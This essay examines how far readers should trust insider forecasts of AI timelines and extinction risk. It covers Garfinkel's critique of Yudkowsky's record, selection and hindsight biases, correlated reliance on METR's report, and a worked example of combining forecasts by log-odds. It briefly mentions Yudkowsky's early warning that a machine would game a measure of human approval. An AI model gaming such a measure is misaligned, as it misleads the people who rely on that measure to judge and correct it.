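In 2022 Yudkowsky said that AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone, and many readers took the estimate seriously because it was his. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that they should give it no more weight than an estimate from any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He did not dispute that Yudkowsky's arguments were worth reading. His own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

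Garfinkel's clearest evidence was Yudkowsky's failed predictions of when nanotechnology and the Singularity Institute's AI would arrive. He also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that a small team with little computing power would set off a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which had not yet failed but looked likely to. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated unfinished arguments as nearly decisive. The early case for AI risk usually assumed a very sudden takeoff, and a later version relied on the theorem about consistent preferences that Omohundro had used. Critics say this theorem is of little use for predicting how real AIs will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky did not seem to have taken these mistakes into account.

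Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often mentioned his own successes. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. A list like this is useful to readers who have heard only about the successes, but it can't be used to work out a success rate.

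Some readers objected to the use of forecasts that Yudkowsky had made by age 21 and had since disowned. One compared it to judging adults by their high-school essays. Others answered that disowned forecasts are still part of a person's record, and that what matters is whether the person now forecasts differently. There is some evidence that Yudkowsky does. In 2021 he discussed the date he had given for the Singularity in 1999, when, he said, almost nobody put probabilities on such forecasts. He argued that giving a clear date had let him notice he was wrong, whereas a wide range based on the same bad reasoning would have hidden the mistake. This is a good argument for making clear forecasts, but it doesn't show that his next forecast will be more accurate.

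In a more interesting objection, one commenter distinguished originality from calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The commenter argued that very few people come up with important new ideas, that those who do will make some bad predictions, and that cautious people with clean records have often just said less. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and still give his overall picture a good deal of weight.

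The commenter gave the example of deciding whether to fund a project that is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure he is right and everybody else puts the chance at 10%. A donor who ignores him uses 10%. Another donor halves his estimate to 45% to correct for overconfidence and gives it a weight of 0.3. That donor's estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. The project looks about twice as valuable to the second donor, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in such decisions.

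Another commenter replied that the exact probability of AI killing everyone can greatly change how someone would divide money between AI risk and pandemic prevention. If the probability is 99.99%, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case out of 10,000. If it is 50%, preventing the pandemic does so in one case out of two.

Both commenters have a point, because people defer to experts for different purposes. Someone choosing what to study should weigh originality heavily, and Yudkowsky's early warning that a machine would game a measure of human approval deserved study. Someone who needs a date or a probability should care about calibration, where Garfinkel's case is stronger. Over the last four years, Yudkowsky has also turned out to be partly right in the 2008 example. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as he expected, but it is doing so inside companies with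 thousands of employees and enormous amounts of computing power, which he did not expect.

### Selection, hindsight and incentives

Even a good record can mislead, because people choose which records to look at after they know the results. If 64 people answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right, and that person will get the attention. Readers remember Legg's 2011 post because 2028 now looks like a plausible date for AGI. If AI had stalled in 2015, people would be quoting one of the sceptics. Legg's forecast is better evidence than a lucky guess because he gave a probability distribution and a reason for it, but a fair test would also count everyone else who extended the same trends.

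Selection also affects who becomes an insider. People who think AGI is a century away seldom spend their careers trying to build it or prevent its dangers. Garfinkel notes that the average estimate of AI risk, even among people who have studied it, may therefore be too high. Asking more insiders would not fix this, since the same selection applies to all of them.

Hindsight makes old statements seem clearer than they were, as with the Moravec passage that some people now read as a forecast for 2028. Exact numbers help prevent this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare their scenario's figures with what had happened. They found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff they had described for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They graded their own predictions, but other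 people can check the numbers.

Recent forecasts usually underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did so by less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the middle estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved such a problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

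Todd's scoring covers a period of fast progress, which favours optimists. Some of the forecasts he graded were his own, though he reports his misses. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. If company leaders' longer-range forecasts are as optimistic as their six-month ones, Hassabis's estimate of two to three years becomes two to nine. That is a large extrapolation, but it shows that even a small bias in near-term forecasts could mean an error of several years in longer-range ones.

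Insiders also rely on the same evidence. Mowshowitz discusses new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel as reactions to METR's report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. People who study the same question should read each other's work, but if METR's estimate is too high, all these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

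Insiders have reasons to exaggerate progress and sometimes to understate it. Cotra mentions that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company selling shares benefits from seeming to be ahead, but this threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy, so the statement also admits a risk. Google DeepMind may want to reassure regulators at some times and impress customers at others. The AI Futures Project wants companies to slow down or pause, and frightening forecasts help its case, although the group will lose credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully. These motives are a reason to look for measurements, but we cannot use them to determine which forecast is wrong.

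### How far a short record should move a forecast

One could learn little from the best-documented early record. On the five claims in the 2008 debate that got a clear verdict, Hanson did better on three and Yudkowsky on two. Suppose that before seeing any verdicts, a reader considers every long-run share of wins for Hanson, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. After s wins in n contests, the expected share is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Hanson's is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 4/7, and Yudkowsky's is 3/7.

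If Hanson's two overlapping wins on sharing count as one, he loses his lead. The score is then two each, and each man's expected share is 3/6, or one half.

Suppose an insider gives AGI before 2028 a 65% chance, as Legg does for his version of it, and an imaginary outsider gives it 20%. One common way to combine forecasts is to average their log-odds. An event's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it doesn't. For 65%, this is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and for 20% it is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. With equal weights the average is −0.38, which converts back to a probability of 41%.

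If the insider had Hanson's record and the outsider had Yudkowsky's, giving the insider's forecast a weight of 4/7 and the outsider's 3/7 would raise the result to 44%. If the records were swapped, the result would be 37%.

| Record of insider against outsider | Weight on the insider's 65% | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No record, or 2–2 | 1/2 | 41% |
| 3–2 | 4/7 | 44% |
| 2–3 | 3/7 | 37% |
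| 45–5 | 46/52 | 60% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made these forecasts, and winning arguments about the nature of AI is a different skill from forecasting dates. But the example shows that a record of five claims should move a forecast by only a few percentage points, while a long and lopsided record could move it a lot. The choice of outsider matters more than the short record. If the outsider had said 5% instead of 20%, equal weights would give 24% instead of 41%.

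### Rules for using an insider's forecast

Readers can better judge insider forecasts by weighing claims about what drives AI progress separately from claims about dates. Leitl was right that AI would need a great deal of hardware but expected evolution to do the learning. Yudkowsky was right that AI would help build better AI but expected this more than a decade too early. An insider today may likewise be right that AI is speeding up research but wrong that it will replace researchers in 2027. Someone who works in a leading laboratory has seen good evidence about what currently improves its models, but that evidence is less useful for predicting when the last obstacle will be overcome.

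Readers can check an insider's forecast by identifying what the insider's own project assumes and working out what the date would be without that assumption. Yudkowsky's date moved from 2025 to 2008 once he based it on his own design. The AI Futures Project makes this check fairly easy because it publishes several methods. One version of its model includes the growing effect of AI on research and gives a middle date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent pace gives the second half of 2027, and extending what employees say about their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The forecast therefore doesn't depend entirely on further acceleration, though it still requires the recent pace to be real.

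It helps to group forecasts by their evidence before counting them. After November's changes, several people who cite METR's report should count as little more than one source, and Google DeepMind's steady internal trend should count as another. A new measurement from a different company should get more weight than another forecast based on an existing measurement.

Outsiders' forecasts need correcting as well as insiders'. Superforecasters underestimated the probability of every AI result in the tournament that began in 2022, and Todd found the same bias more recently. A cautious forecast from someone outside the field is therefore not neutral, and averaging it with an insider's forecast may still give a date that is too late.

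How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on which event it predicts and what conditions it assumes. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive years before AGI as Hassabis defines it, so the two men could give different dates and both be right. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause in 2027 would leave it untested.

Forecasts that could soon be proved wrong deserve more weight. If AI's contribution to research is growing as fast as the AI Futures Project thinks, a repeat of METR's study in the spring of 2027 should find a speed-up well above 1.7, and other companies should begin to report one too. If the repeat study finds 1.3 again by the stricter method, the case for 2027 will be much weaker.
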